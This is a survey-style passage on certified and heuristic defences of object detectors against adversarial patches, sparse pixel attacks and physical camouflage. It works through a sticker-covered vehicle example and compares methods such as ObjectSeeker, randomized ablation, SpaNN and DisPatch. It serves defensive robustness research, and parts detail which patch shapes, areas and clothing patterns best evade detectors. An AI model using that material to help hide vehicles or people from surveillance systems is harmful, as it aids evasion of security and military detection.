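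The strip shows 17.5% of the vehicle, about half of what the clean band contains. The gaps between the columns of stickers are 30 pixels wide, and some may hold a strip 21 pixels wide and 120 tall, which shows 10.5% of the vehicle. Half-image masks can also leave up to 20 pixels of the roof or lower edge visible, along with everything beyond it.

If the detector recognises the vehicle from the 200×21 strip and draws a tight box around it, the object passes at T = 0. The formula guarantees only that the output covers 0.6 × 4,200 / 24,000 = 10.5% of the vehicle. A real detector may well fail to recognise a vehicle with 0.8 confidence from a strip of that shape.

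More lines would preserve more of the band. With 127 lines, 5 pixels apart, at least 35 of its 40 pixels remain. The full set of rectangles then grows to about 68 million, but this layout needs only the full-width horizontal strips, because one mask from above and one from below remove both rows of stickers. Using only those strips takes 8,256 images and protects against any attack that leaves such a strip clear.

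A certificate against eight stickers anywhere on the vehicle is far harder, since the K + 1 test then requires nine good rectangles. With lines 21 pixels apart, the vehicle usually has room for nine pieces of 42×21 pixels, separated by 21-pixel gaps that are too wide for one sticker to bridge. Each piece shows less than 4% of the vehicle, and the detector would have to recognise the vehicle from each piece alone.

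### Do these defences need to know the size and number of patches?

Zheng and colleagues remark that a preset patch size and number limit certified defences, which is true of the certificates but mostly untrue of the systems that would be deployed. DetectorGuard with clipping has no setting for patch size or number, and ObjectSeeker has none for size, as they acknowledge in their supplement. ObjectSeeker's mask set depends on the number of patches only up to four. Beyond that, one set handles any number but requires many more detector runs.

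The benchmark paper also says that ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches because it enumerates possible patch locations. At inference, ObjectSeeker enumerates masks, and the number of masks stops growing at K = 4. Certification does enumerate locations, and even with the 100 blocks described above, the number of combinations rises from 5,050 for two patches to 4.4 million for four and about 3 × 10^11 for eight. The K + 1 test avoids that enumeration for objects that pass it.

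Zheng and colleagues also ran their T-SEA test with two patches. Compared with one patch, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard each lost less than 0.3 points of average precision, while the undefended detector lost 2.4. Zheng and colleagues give no three-patch figure for either certified defence, but NutNet, the best heuristic defence, lost 3.4 points with two patches and 5.3 with three.

The certified defences lost almost no performance on this benchmark, although ObjectSeeker's certified recall against over-patches fell by more than two thirds in its own two-patch test. These results are compatible because the benchmark tests one known attack at positions its designers chose, whereas a certificate must rule out a successful attack at every pair of positions.

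### Certificates for pixels instead of boxes

Segmentation offers another way to certify that an object is present. Demasked Smoothing, Yatsura and colleagues' voting method for segmentation, certifies the label of each pixel. If it certifies a pixel as "car", no allowed attack can change that label. One certified car pixel inside the true box is comparable to ObjectSeeker's guarantee at T = 0. The pixel guarantee is stronger in one way, because the attacker can neither remove a true label nor add a false one at a certified pixel.

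But pixel labels don't separate objects, so two cars parked side by side may form one area. The share of certified pixels also differs from certified recall, because large regions such as road and sky can make up most of the certified pixels. Demasked Smoothing certified 42.0% of pixels against two tiny patches, but that figure doesn't measure how many cars or people the method would protect.

The method has too few columns to handle the eight stickers. Its recovery rule requires 4K + 1 = 33 ablations, each with at least one column of its own, and a 640-pixel image has only 32 columns of 20 pixels. A certificate restricted to this layout needs fewer ablations because the two rows of stickers line up vertically. Four sticker widths touch at most eight columns, so 17 ablations are enough if they all agree. Each would show about two columns, or 6% of the image.

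### Later work on certified detection

No newer object detector with a patch certificate turned up in the literature of 2025 and 2026, although one may exist. The abstract of *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) reports that Ad_YOLO+ improves "provable robustness" against square patches anywhere on the image, but it mentions no procedure for proving a guarantee. It describes Ad_YOLO+ as a YOLOv5 detector with an extra layer that learns to recognise patches from a training set of patched images.

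PatchDEMUX is a certified defence for classifiers that list every kind of object in a scene. It doesn't produce bounding boxes, but it limits false labels as well as missed ones, which neither ObjectSeeker nor DetectorGuard does. With one 2% patch on MS COCO, Jacob and colleagues report a certified precision of 51.0% at a certified recall of 50%, which rises to 56.0% with an extra argument for the single-patch case.

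Other research certifies detectors against small changes spread over the whole image. *LipSSD*, a detector designed to limit how much its output can change with its input, is meant to improve measured robustness rather than provide a certificate. *LipSSD* (2026) also reviews certified detection and describes formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations directly, as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

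*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a yearly contest for verification tools, shows the scale these methods have reached. It includes a detection task based on YOLOv2, but with a much smaller network and images of 52×52 pixels, one sixty-fourth as many as in a 416×416 image. A tool succeeds if it proves that at least one box still detects the object with enough confidence under every allowed change, which is a guarantee against hiding.

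In principle, the same tools could certify against patches by letting the pixels in one region take any value, but the verifier would have to repeat the proof for every region in the region set. That means 2,025 proofs per object for one 8×8 patch on a 52×52 image, and about two million for two patches.

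## Certificates that ignore shape: limits on pixel count and on total change

Patch certificates cover regions of a stated shape and size, which makes scattered stickers hard to certify against. Two other kinds of certificate assume nothing about shape. One limits the number of pixels the attacker may change, wherever they are, and the other limits the total size of the change, summed over the image.

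With a pixel-count limit, the region set contains every choice of that many pixels. A certificate against any 3,200 changed pixels would cover the eight stickers on the vehicle in any layout, as well as netting or paint with the same total area. Researchers have certified only much smaller pixel counts.

### Keeping a few random pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, built the defence from which their band and block method later grew. It works in three steps:

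1. Choose k of the image's d pixels at random and blank out the rest, using a code that no real colour has.
2. Classify what is left, and repeat this with thousands of new random choices.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Suppose the attacker has changed ρ pixels. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels from d, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid every attacked pixel. The chance that a sample contains at least one attacked pixel is therefore

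Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

Samples without attacked pixels are the same before and after the attack, so the attack can change the probability of any label by at most Δ. If the classifier labels a share p of the samples correctly and p − Δ is more than one half, the correct label keeps its majority. Since p can't exceed 1, this requires Δ to be below one half. When the attacked share of the image is small, this means k × ρ / d can be at most about 0.69.

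There are too many ways to choose the pixels to try them all, so the defender estimates p from 10,000 samples. The guarantee therefore holds with 95% confidence, whereas the band and block certificates are exact.

On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels kept, the method classified 96.7% of clean images correctly. Its median certificate was 8 pixels, meaning that at least half of the test images had the right label and a guarantee against any 8 changed pixels. A known attack needed a median of 31 pixels to succeed, so the true median robustness lies between 8 and 31 pixels.

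On ImageNet, with 1,000 of 50,176 pixels kept, clean accuracy was 61.0% and the median certificate was 16 pixels. Among the images certified for the right label, the median was 33. The formula caps the certificate at 34 pixels when 1,000 are kept, even for a perfect classifier, so a better classifier would mainly certify more images and barely raise the pixel limit.

### Five pixels of a vehicle

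The eight stickers cover 3,200 of the 409,600 pixels in the running example. Δ stays below one half only if the defender keeps 88 pixels or fewer. The vehicle fills 5.9% of the image, so about five of those 88 pixels fall on it. With 88 pixels, the classifier would have to be right on more than 99.8% of the samples. If it were right on 80%, the defender could keep only 45 pixels, with two or three on the vehicle. Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier, which only had to tell ten digits apart, was right on 32% of images when given five pixels.

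Moving the camera closer doesn't help, because the stickers grow with the vehicle. As long as all the attacked pixels are on the object, the number of kept pixels that land on it is about 0.69 divided by the share of the object under attack. The stickers cover 13% of the vehicle, which gives five pixels at any distance. Cropping the image to the vehicle doesn't help either, since the limit is then four pixels. For 100 kept pixels to land on the vehicle, the attacker would have to be limited to about 170 pixels, less than half of one sticker.

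Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that their version of the bound for randomized ablation is tight for a classifier that returns one label. No certificate for this method can therefore cover more pixels without some assumption about how the underlying classifier behaves.

### What ignoring shape costs against one patch

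In their later patch paper, Levine and Feizi measured how much ignoring patch shape weakens certification. They ran randomized ablation against a single 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, and it certified 13.3% of images with 25 kept pixels and none with 50 or more, compared with 57.6% for column bands.

A sample of 25 random pixels has a 46% chance of including part of the patch, so the classifier must be right on more than 96% of samples. A band four pixels wide contains five times as many pixels, but only a quarter of the bands touch the patch. Bands touch it less often because neighbouring pixels tend to be either all clean or all attacked, while each scattered pixel adds another chance of hitting the patch.

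The 13.3% understates what randomized ablation can certify, because 25 was the smallest number of kept pixels that they tried on CIFAR-10. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, tuned that number and certified 28.2% with the original method and 36.4% with Jia and colleagues' version. Even when tuned, randomized ablation certifies about 21 percentage points fewer images than column bands against one compact patch, but its guarantee also holds when the 25 pixels are scattered across the image.

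### Splitting the pixels into disjoint groups

Hammoudeh and Lowd's own defence, feature partition aggregation, divides the pixels among T small classifiers so that each pixel goes to exactly one of them. An attacker who changes ρ pixels can change at most ρ votes, so the winning label is safe if its lead is more than 2ρ. The guarantee is exact because it needs no random sampling. It also covers an attacker who tampers with the same ρ pixels throughout the training data, because each classifier learns only from its own pixels.

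Giving each classifier evenly spaced pixels from across the image, instead of dividing the pixels at random, raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified by up to 15.6 percentage points. A run-off gives a smaller further gain, raising the median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13. In the run-off, every classifier chooses between the two labels that led the first vote, so classifiers that first voted for other labels also affect the result.

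With 180 classifiers, the method certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 24 pixels, although each classifier saw only five or six pixels of the image. It certified 41.0% against changes to any 25 pixels, about 17 points less than column bands certify against a 5×5 patch. BagCert, the voting defence with small receptive fields, certified 43.1% to 60.2% against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on their shape. But with 7×7 receptive fields, each changed pixel can affect 49 of BagCert's 1,024 local scores, so BagCert can't certify any image against more than ten freely placed pixels.

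For the eight stickers, the defender would need at least 6,401 classifiers, each with 64 pixels of the image and fewer than four on the vehicle. The defender could instead give each classifier whole 20×20 blocks. A sticker overlaps at most four blocks, so all eight reach at most 32 classifiers, and 65 are enough if they all agree. But the vehicle covers only 60 blocks, so each classifier would get about one block of it and some might get none. The certificate would also depend on the attack's shape, because 3,200 separate pixels could reach every block.

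### Other certificates for sparse attacks

Chiang and colleagues included preliminary results for sparse attacks in their 2020 paper on certified patch defences. They adapted their range-tracking method by assuming that, for each unit in the network's first layer, the attacker changes the ρ pixels with the largest weights. This overestimates the attack, since a real attacker has to choose one set of pixels for all the units.

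They compared certified accuracy with that of randomized ablation:

| Changed pixels | MNIST, range tracking | MNIST, ablation | CIFAR-10, range tracking | CIFAR-10, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

Range tracking is much better on MNIST, though the ablation model used the settings that maximized its median certificate, so ablation might do better at 10 pixels with other settings. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for 10 pixels classified 37.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.3% for ablation.

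The best range-tracking results came from simple networks in which every first-layer unit takes the whole image as input. A 3×3 convolutional filter covers only nine pixels, so the method would have to assume that an attacker who can change ten pixels controls the filter's entire input. Even with its first filters enlarged to 11×11 pixels, a convolutional network certified 13.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 25.6% for the simple network. Chiang and colleagues thought their approach was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

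Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, propose a classifier, Box-NN, that resembles the ideal defence of choosing the nearest clean image. Box-NN learns a set of "boxes" for each class, where a box is a range of allowed values for every pixel. An image's distance from a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one, so the label is safe if the number of changed pixels is less than half the difference between the distance to the nearest box and the distance to the nearest box with another label.

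The table shows each method's median certificate in pixels. The figures for Jia and colleagues come from Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests. In their own ImageNet test, Jia and colleagues certified 60.8% of images against five changed pixels.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, randomized ablation | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| Jia and colleagues, tighter bound | 10 | 10 | no median reported |
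| Hammoudeh and Lowd, disjoint groups | 12 | 13 | not tested |
| Pal and colleagues, nearest box | 13 | not tested | not tested |

Box-NN also reached 22 pixels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, compared with 16 for randomized ablation. Pal and colleagues say the boxes are harder to learn on more complicated images.

Thirteen pixels are 1.3% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the stickers cover 0.78% of the image they appear in. The stickers' share of the vehicle, about 13%, is a better comparison, because the subject of a CIFAR-10 image usually fills much of the frame. Covering that share of a subject that filled the whole frame would take about 137 pixels, ten times the best median.

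Other researchers verify a trained network directly against few-pixel attacks. Their tools usually work with convex sets, in which the average of any two members is also a member. Images with one changed pixel don't form such a set, because averaging two of them can give an image with two changed pixels. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) identifies the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed images and shows how to compute exact bounds over it. This method made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

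### Detectors and limits on total change

All of these pixel-count certificates are for classifiers, and there seems to be no published one for an object detector. Detectors do have certificates against attacks with limited total change. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presented one a year before DetectorGuard, the first certified detector for patches. It measures an attack by its L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1.

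Their method, median smoothing, turns an ordinary detector into a certified one without retraining it:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.25.
2. Remove most of the noise with a separate network and run the detector on each copy.
3. Sort the boxes from each copy by class and position, so that boxes in the same place on different lists usually belong to the same object.
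4. Take the median of each box coordinate across the copies.

Averaging would be less reliable, because a few stray boxes can pull an average a long way but hardly move a median. If the attack is small compared with the noise, it can only slightly change how often a coordinate falls below any given value. For attacks with an L2 size below 0.36, the new median must lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the values from the clean image. The defender checks the most extreme boxes these limits allow, and certifies the object if all of them have an IoU above 0.5 with the true box and the class label can't change.

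The method also limits how many boxes an attacker can make the detector report, so unlike ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, it gives a guarantee on precision.

The guarantee is weak in practice. On MS COCO, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on clean images from 48.7% to 31.9%, and the certified average precision was 4.2%. Two detectors that outperformed YOLOv3 without the defence had certified figures below 2%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed YOLOv3, recall fell by only 1.1%, which suggests that the detector is much more robust than the certified figure indicates, though a stronger attack might do more damage.

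They suggest extending the method to patches with Levine and Feizi's bands, and random pixels should work too. If each copy keeps k random pixels instead of having noise added, an attack on ρ pixels can shift any percentile by at most Δ, so the median stays between two percentiles of the clean results. That would give a detector a pixel-count certificate, but against the eight stickers it would have to draw a box around the vehicle from the same five pixels.

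### How a real sticker compares with the certified radius

Changing one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.7, which is nearly five times the certified radius of 0.36. A patch covering 1% of a 224×224 image has 502 pixels. Changing all of them completely gives an L2 size of √(3 × 502), or about 39, which is over 100 times the radius. For the eight stickers, the L2 size is 98.

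The radius covers only stickers that change the colour values beneath them by less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale, on average. Real stickers change them by much more, even though they rarely turn black into white. Covering a change of 98 with the same percentiles would require noise with a standard deviation of about 68, where the full range from black to white is 1.

Jia and colleagues converted the total-change certificates of a standard noise-based classifier into pixel-count certificates. The converted certificates covered 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images against one changed pixel and none against four. Their own method certified 63.6% of images against five changed pixels.

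Even a faint change can exceed the certified radius when it is spread over a large image. A one-step change to every colour value in a 640×640 image has an L2 size of 4.3, twelve times the radius. The certificate covers one-step changes to up to about 8,400 of the image's 1.2 million values, which nobody would see. An attacker could make such a change by editing a digital file, but not by using a printed sticker.

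Pixel-count certificates suit attackers who control a few inputs completely. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of an attacker who has taken over one sensor in a network and can set its reading to anything. The equivalent for images is control of about a dozen pixels in a small photograph or a few dozen in a larger one.

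## What attacks and camouflage made of many separate pieces do to detectors

Certificates weaken quickly when an attacker can use several patches or scattered pixels, but how much this matters depends on how well such attacks work. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues used a few black and white stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign, and later experiments made a detector miss the sign. Most evidence since then comes from digitally edited images, with less from printed patterns placed in front of a camera.

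### A contest with limits on pixels and pieces

In 2020, Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a contest, part of that year's CIKM AnalytiCup, in which 1,701 teams tried to stop object detectors from finding objects while changing as little of each image as possible. Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020) describe the rules and their winning entry in *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*. Teams received about 1,000 MS COCO photographs, resized to 500×500 pixels, and could change at most 5,000 pixels (2%) in each, in at most ten separate regions. They had access to two of the four target detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, but knew nothing about the other two.

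For each image and detector, the score was

(share of boxes removed) × (2 − changed pixels / 5,000)

An attack that removed every box in an image scored between 1 and 2 for each detector, depending on how many pixels it used. The maximum total score over 1,000 images and four detectors was 8,000, and the winners scored 3,761.

Bao's *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* describes the fourth-place entry and gives separate scores for the known and unknown detectors. The last column below follows from the score formula.

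| Target | Score | Ceiling | Boxes removed per image, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 (known) | 1,610 | 2,000 | at least 80% |
| Faster R-CNN (known) | 1,174 | 2,000 | at least 59% |
| Two unknown detectors, together | 356 | 4,000 | at most 18% |

The YOLOv4 score also implies that Bao changed at most 1,950 pixels per image on average, or 0.78% of the image, even if every box had disappeared. The eight stickers in the running example cover the same share of their image. The attack was far weaker against the detectors that Bao couldn't examine.

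A single compact patch seems to need more area. In *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), no patch smaller than 60×60 pixels, about 2% of the image, succeeded more than half the time. Success passed 90% at 100×100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image. The comparison is rough because the size test used eight images and a universal patch, which has to work on any image, while the contest entrants could tailor their changes to each photograph.

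Thin shapes did well in the contest. In *Object Hider* (2020), Zhao, Yan and Wei report that their better method scored 1,507 with solid patches, 2,400 with grid-like ones and 3,071 with grids of several sizes. *DPAttack* (2020), from the second-placed team, also used grids and reports that they fooled most detectors. But the scoring favours grids, because one that keeps half of a patch's pixels can earn up to 50% more for hiding the same objects. Zhao and colleagues also combined several versions of the attack to raise their score. Their results show that an attacker can thin out a patch without weakening it much, but they don't show that the gaps make it stronger.

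The limit of ten regions didn't keep the attacks compact. According to *Code for paper 'Fooling Object Detectors'*, from the team that placed 17th, the organisers counted pixels as connected even if they touched only at a corner. A line one pixel wide is therefore a single region, however long it is. On the vehicle in the running example, a line from end to end and another crossing it from top to bottom would form one region of 319 pixels. It would cover 1.3% of the vehicle, but the smallest rectangle around it would cover the whole vehicle.

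Liu and colleagues, like Bao, concentrated their changes on the objects, as Xiang and Mittal would expect a sensible attacker to do. But the changes were thin shapes, and no compact patch could contain them and leave most of the object uncovered.

None of these entries had to keep working when printed, photographed or seen from a different viewpoint, and lines one pixel wide probably wouldn't. The results are still relevant to certificates because certificates assume an attacker who can set pixels exactly.

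### One patch against two with the same total area

Contest scores can't separate the effect of having more pieces from that of better-shaped ones. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, made a cleaner comparison by running the YOLOv2 detector on the 288 test images of INRIA Person, a standard set of photographs of people. They placed either one patch covering 20% of each person's box at its centre, or two copies of the same patch, diagonally opposite each other and covering 10% each. They counted an attack as effective if the detector lost at least one object it had found in the clean image.

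The published accuracy figures correspond to 66 effective attacks with one patch (23% of the images) and 61 with two (21%). A difference of five images is too small to mean much. The experiment also used a shrunken version of a ready-made pattern, so an attacker who designed a pattern for two positions might do better.

Splitting the patch therefore cost the attacker almost nothing, whereas it cut ObjectSeeker's certified recall against over-patches by more than two thirds.

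Zheng and colleagues also ran their T-SEA test with a third patch. The undefended YOLOv3 lost 2.4 points of average precision with the second patch and another 2.7 with the third. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 43.7 with one patch to 41.0 with two and 36.5 with three. They don't specify in the main text whether the total patch area stayed the same, so some of the decline may come from covering more of each person.

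### Repeated patterns on clothing

Clothing lets an attacker cover a person with many copies of a small element. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) printed several shirts and filmed one person wearing each on a pavement, two metres from the camera. Each video lasted about six seconds and gave roughly 200 frames for YOLOv2.

| Shirt | Frames in which YOLOv2 missed the person | Mean confidence |
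|---|---|---|
| Black and white checkerboard | 0% | 0.83 |
| One patch, 25×19 cm | 22% | 0.50 |
| One patch, 35×25 cm | 43% | 0.33 |
| 8 cm element repeated over the whole shirt | 89% | 0.05 |

Niederhut attributes most of the difference to area, and argues that published clothing attacks have become more successful for the same reason. The experiment can't show whether repetition itself helps, because the repeated pattern also covered much more fabric. Area isn't the only factor, since another patch printed at 35×25 cm, but optimised for a smaller size, never hid the wearer. The frames from one short video are nearly identical, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 independent photographs.

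The repeated pattern worked only against detectors close to the one it was designed for. The YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames, but from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in none. A pattern designed for YOLOv3 hid the wearer from that detector in every frame, from YOLOv2 in 53% and from Faster R-CNN in none. Niederhut notes that earlier studies measured transfer by the drop in average precision, which also falls when boxes are badly placed. Transfer looks much worse when only complete misses are counted.

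Fine detail mattered too. Shrinking the video frames to a quarter of their width and height cut the YOLOv2 pattern's success from 89% to 7%. Heavy JPEG compression, which also removes detail, lowered it only to 74%.

Niederhut also printed three clothing attacks from earlier papers, copying the designs from screenshots, and could not reproduce their reported success. At least one print seems to have been smaller than the original. Poor copies may explain part of the failure, but an attack that needs an exact print is also less of a threat outside the laboratory.

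### Patches around the target and in overhead images

Attackers can also put patches only in the background around objects, as *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) describes. The patches' effect faded with distance, and small objects were easier to disturb than large ones. The paper suggests this is because a detector's fixed-size filters take in more of the surroundings when the object is small. One patch could affect several objects when they stood close together.

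Aircraft and vehicles often take up few pixels in overhead images, so they should be more vulnerable to patches on the ground nearby. Their small size in the image also leaves little room for separate pieces that a camera could resolve.

*Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) tests its attack on 2,000 test images from each of two overhead datasets, DIOR and DOTA. The attack divides each object into a grid and changes half of the cells, nearly four times the share of the object that the eight stickers cover. The changes are also digital edits, so the experiment tests a much stronger attacker than someone with a few painted panels.

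Optimised patterns can also be easy to detect. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes a detector trained to find patches instead of vehicles. The researchers pasted ten known designs onto 1,667 tiles of satellite imagery from the RarePlanes dataset. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999 out of 1. The researchers suggest running such a detector alongside the ordinary one.

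This would work well as an alarm, since an analyst who sees a patch knows something is there. But the detector was tested only on designs it had been trained to find, pasted digitally onto clean images. It might miss a new pattern, or one similar in colour to the ground.

### Nets, paint and tyres

Unlike these attacks, camouflage nets, disruptive paint and improvised covers don't need to be optimised against a particular detector. They cover the object, break up its outline or change how it looks from above.

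The best-known claim that ordinary materials defeat automated recognition is about Russian aircraft. Satellite images from 2023 showed bombers with car tyres on their wings, which some observers thought were protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

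Moore was in a good position to know, but gave no detection rates. The remark doesn't show how large the effect is, or whether it would last once someone trained a model on pictures of tyre-covered planes. Measuring the effect would require comparing the same aircraft with and without tyres, using a named detector and images of the same resolution.

Controls in the patch experiments show why such a comparison matters. Niederhut's checkerboard shirt was as bold as many disruptive paint schemes, yet YOLOv2 found its wearer in every frame. One shirt at two metres is weak evidence about a painted truck seen from the air, but it shows that a striking pattern isn't enough on its own to evade a detector. *Suppress with a Patch* measures success by comparing each optimised patch with a plain white one of the same size in the same place, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of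 covering part of the object.

A net probably works mainly by covering the object. If so, its effect should depend less on the choice of detector than the effect of Niederhut's patterns did, because it hides the same parts of the object from every detector. It would also be harder to undo, because blanking out the strands would not reveal what lies beneath them. Removing an optimised patch, by contrast, can bring a detection back, because the patch was misleading the network and the rest of the object is still visible.

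### Alarms without proofs

Several defences raise an alarm when an image looks attacked, but without any guarantee about the attacks they might miss. Many assume a single patch. Themis, for example, looks for dense clusters of strong activity in the network's first layer, covers them and raises an alarm if the output changes. If there are several patches, covering one may not change the output, because the others can still cause the same wrong answer.

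Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier with one, two or four 32×32 patches, so the total patch area grew with the number of patches. Half of the images in each test were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results cover only attacks that changed the classifier's label.

| Accuracy in telling attacked from clean images | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
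|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |

With four patches, Themis's performance fell almost to chance. NAPGuard, a detector trained to find patches, improved, probably because it had more chances to find one.

SpaNN is Byrd Victorica and colleagues' own defence. Like Themis, it examines activity in the first layer, but it repeats the analysis at 20 cut-offs for strong activity instead of using just one. At each cut-off, it records how many clusters appear and how spread out they are. A small network uses the curves of these values to classify the image as attacked or not. SpaNN's running time doesn't depend on the number of patches, and it was trained only on images with single patches.

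On INRIA Person, again counting only effective attacks, SpaNN was right on 90.2% of images in the one-patch test and 95.1% with two patches on each person. Themis did nearly as well, at 87.9% and 92.6%. ObjectSeeker, adapted to raise alarms, fell from 67.4% in the one-patch test to 59.8% in the two-patch test.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested SpaNN against attackers who knew about it and designed patches to evade it. As the patches became harder to detect, their ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect the patches. But this test used only single patches, and nobody knows how SpaNN would perform against several patches designed together to evade it.

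Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, detect attacks by adding their own patches to the image. One kind, the canary, is a small picture of something unlikely in the scene, such as a zebra. The defence places it wherever the detector has evidence of a person too weak to pass the detection threshold. In a clean image the detector finds the zebra. An attack that hides a person tends to hide a nearby zebra too, so a missing zebra triggers the alarm. Another kind, the woodpecker, counteracts the attack, and the alarm sounds if the detector then finds a person it had missed.

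The defence puts a canary beside each suspected person, so it doesn't need to know how many pieces the attack has. It takes about 0.1 seconds per image. It can also randomly vary the canaries and their positions, so an attacker can't prepare for one fixed arrangement. Feng and colleagues tested it on 688 examples against attackers with full knowledge of the method, and report that the attackers could not "completely bypass" it, though some attacks may have partly succeeded.

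### Defences that remove the attack

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark gives the broadest comparison of defences that try to remove the patch. Averaged over 13 attacks and 11 detectors, average precision for people was 30.7 with no defence. NutNet raised it to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and NAPGuard to 75.9. Their worst cases differed more, at 55.8, 41.0 and 46.9 respectively. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

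The scores of these three also fell only modestly with extra patches. With Faster R-CNN and three patches instead of one, NutNet fell from 86.1 to 81.4, NAPGuard from 85.9 to 81.4 and PAD from 84.7 to 80.9. But these scores come from a known attack that took no account of the defences. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested attacks that did take the defences into account. NutNet, the best performer overall, was easier to bypass than DIFFender, a weaker defence that relies on a randomised image generator.

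Some of the defences did poorly against irregular shapes. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to methods that look for rectangles or learned from too few kinds of patch, which would be a problem with net fragments or torn stickers. They leave attacks printed across clothes or cars to future work. Training on more varied data helped, though not always enough. SAC, a defence that learns to outline patches, had an average precision of 34.3 against a T-shirt attack, which rose to 64.5 after training on a much more varied set that did not include that attack. The same retraining raised Adyolo, a detector that learns to recognise patches, from 8.2 to 37.5.

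Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to repaint the image instead of blanking out parts of it:

1. Divide the image into a 32×32 checkerboard. The generator repaints half of the squares using the others as context, and then does the reverse, so that it has repainted everything.
2. Compare the repainted image with the original and sort the pixels into those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
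3. Use the repainted version where the change was large and keep the original pixels elsewhere.

The method relies on the generator having been trained on ordinary photographs. The generator tends to replace an adversarial pattern with something ordinary, so attacked pixels usually change the most. No step depends on the number, shape or position of the patches.

Ma and colleagues tested DisPatch on INRIA Person, with a patch on every person in the image. The table gives average precision for an ordinary optimised patch and for a texture designed for clothing.

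| Detector and attack | No defence | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, patch | 49.8 | 81.1 | 90.3 |
| YOLOv3, texture | 74.7 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, patch | 51.0 | 91.4 | 93.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, texture | 59.8 | 88.8 | 81.8 |
| DETR, patch | 65.6 | 88.9 | 93.2 |
| DETR, texture | 87.1 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

DisPatch did best in every row except Faster R-CNN with the texture. One possible reason for the exception is that DisPatch repaints each square using neighbouring squares as context, and in the middle of a large patterned area those squares are also under attack. The problem would be worse on a garment or vehicle completely covered in the pattern.

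The texture test is milder than its name suggests. Ma and colleagues set the texture's height to a quarter of the diagonal of the person's box. If the texture is square and the box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, the texture covers about 18% of the box, compared with 12% for the ordinary patch. Each person therefore carried one larger patch, so the experiment doesn't show how DisPatch handles many separate pieces on one target.

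ObjectSeeker did worse in these tests than no defence. Across Faster R-CNN and DETR, its average precision under attack was 49.7, compared with 70.4 for the undefended detectors. Ma and colleagues blame the number of patches in each image, which breaks the one-patch assumption behind the default mask set. That can't be the whole explanation, because ObjectSeeker keeps the boxes the detector finds in the unmasked image, so it should not lose people already detected. Yet its average recall fell, even on clean images. It probably discards low-confidence boxes that count towards the undefended detector's score.

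Ma and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about DisPatch and looked for patterns that would survive repainting. With DisPatch, YOLOv3's average precision never fell below its earlier scores of 90.3 against the ordinary patch and 84.0 against a more natural-looking one. But the tailored patches were also much weaker against the undefended detector, which scored 49.8 against the original ordinary patch and at least 76.1 against the tailored versions. The experiment, which didn't include the clothing texture, shows that one way of tailoring the attack fails, but a better one may exist.

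Ma and colleagues filmed a person with a printed 12-inch patch attached. They counted a miss whenever no well-placed box had a confidence above 0.9, which is a demanding standard. Indoors, YOLOv3 missed the person in 99% of frames without a defence and 20% with DisPatch. Faster R-CNN's misses fell from 42% to 2%. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, and they recommend it for searching recorded footage rather than for driving.

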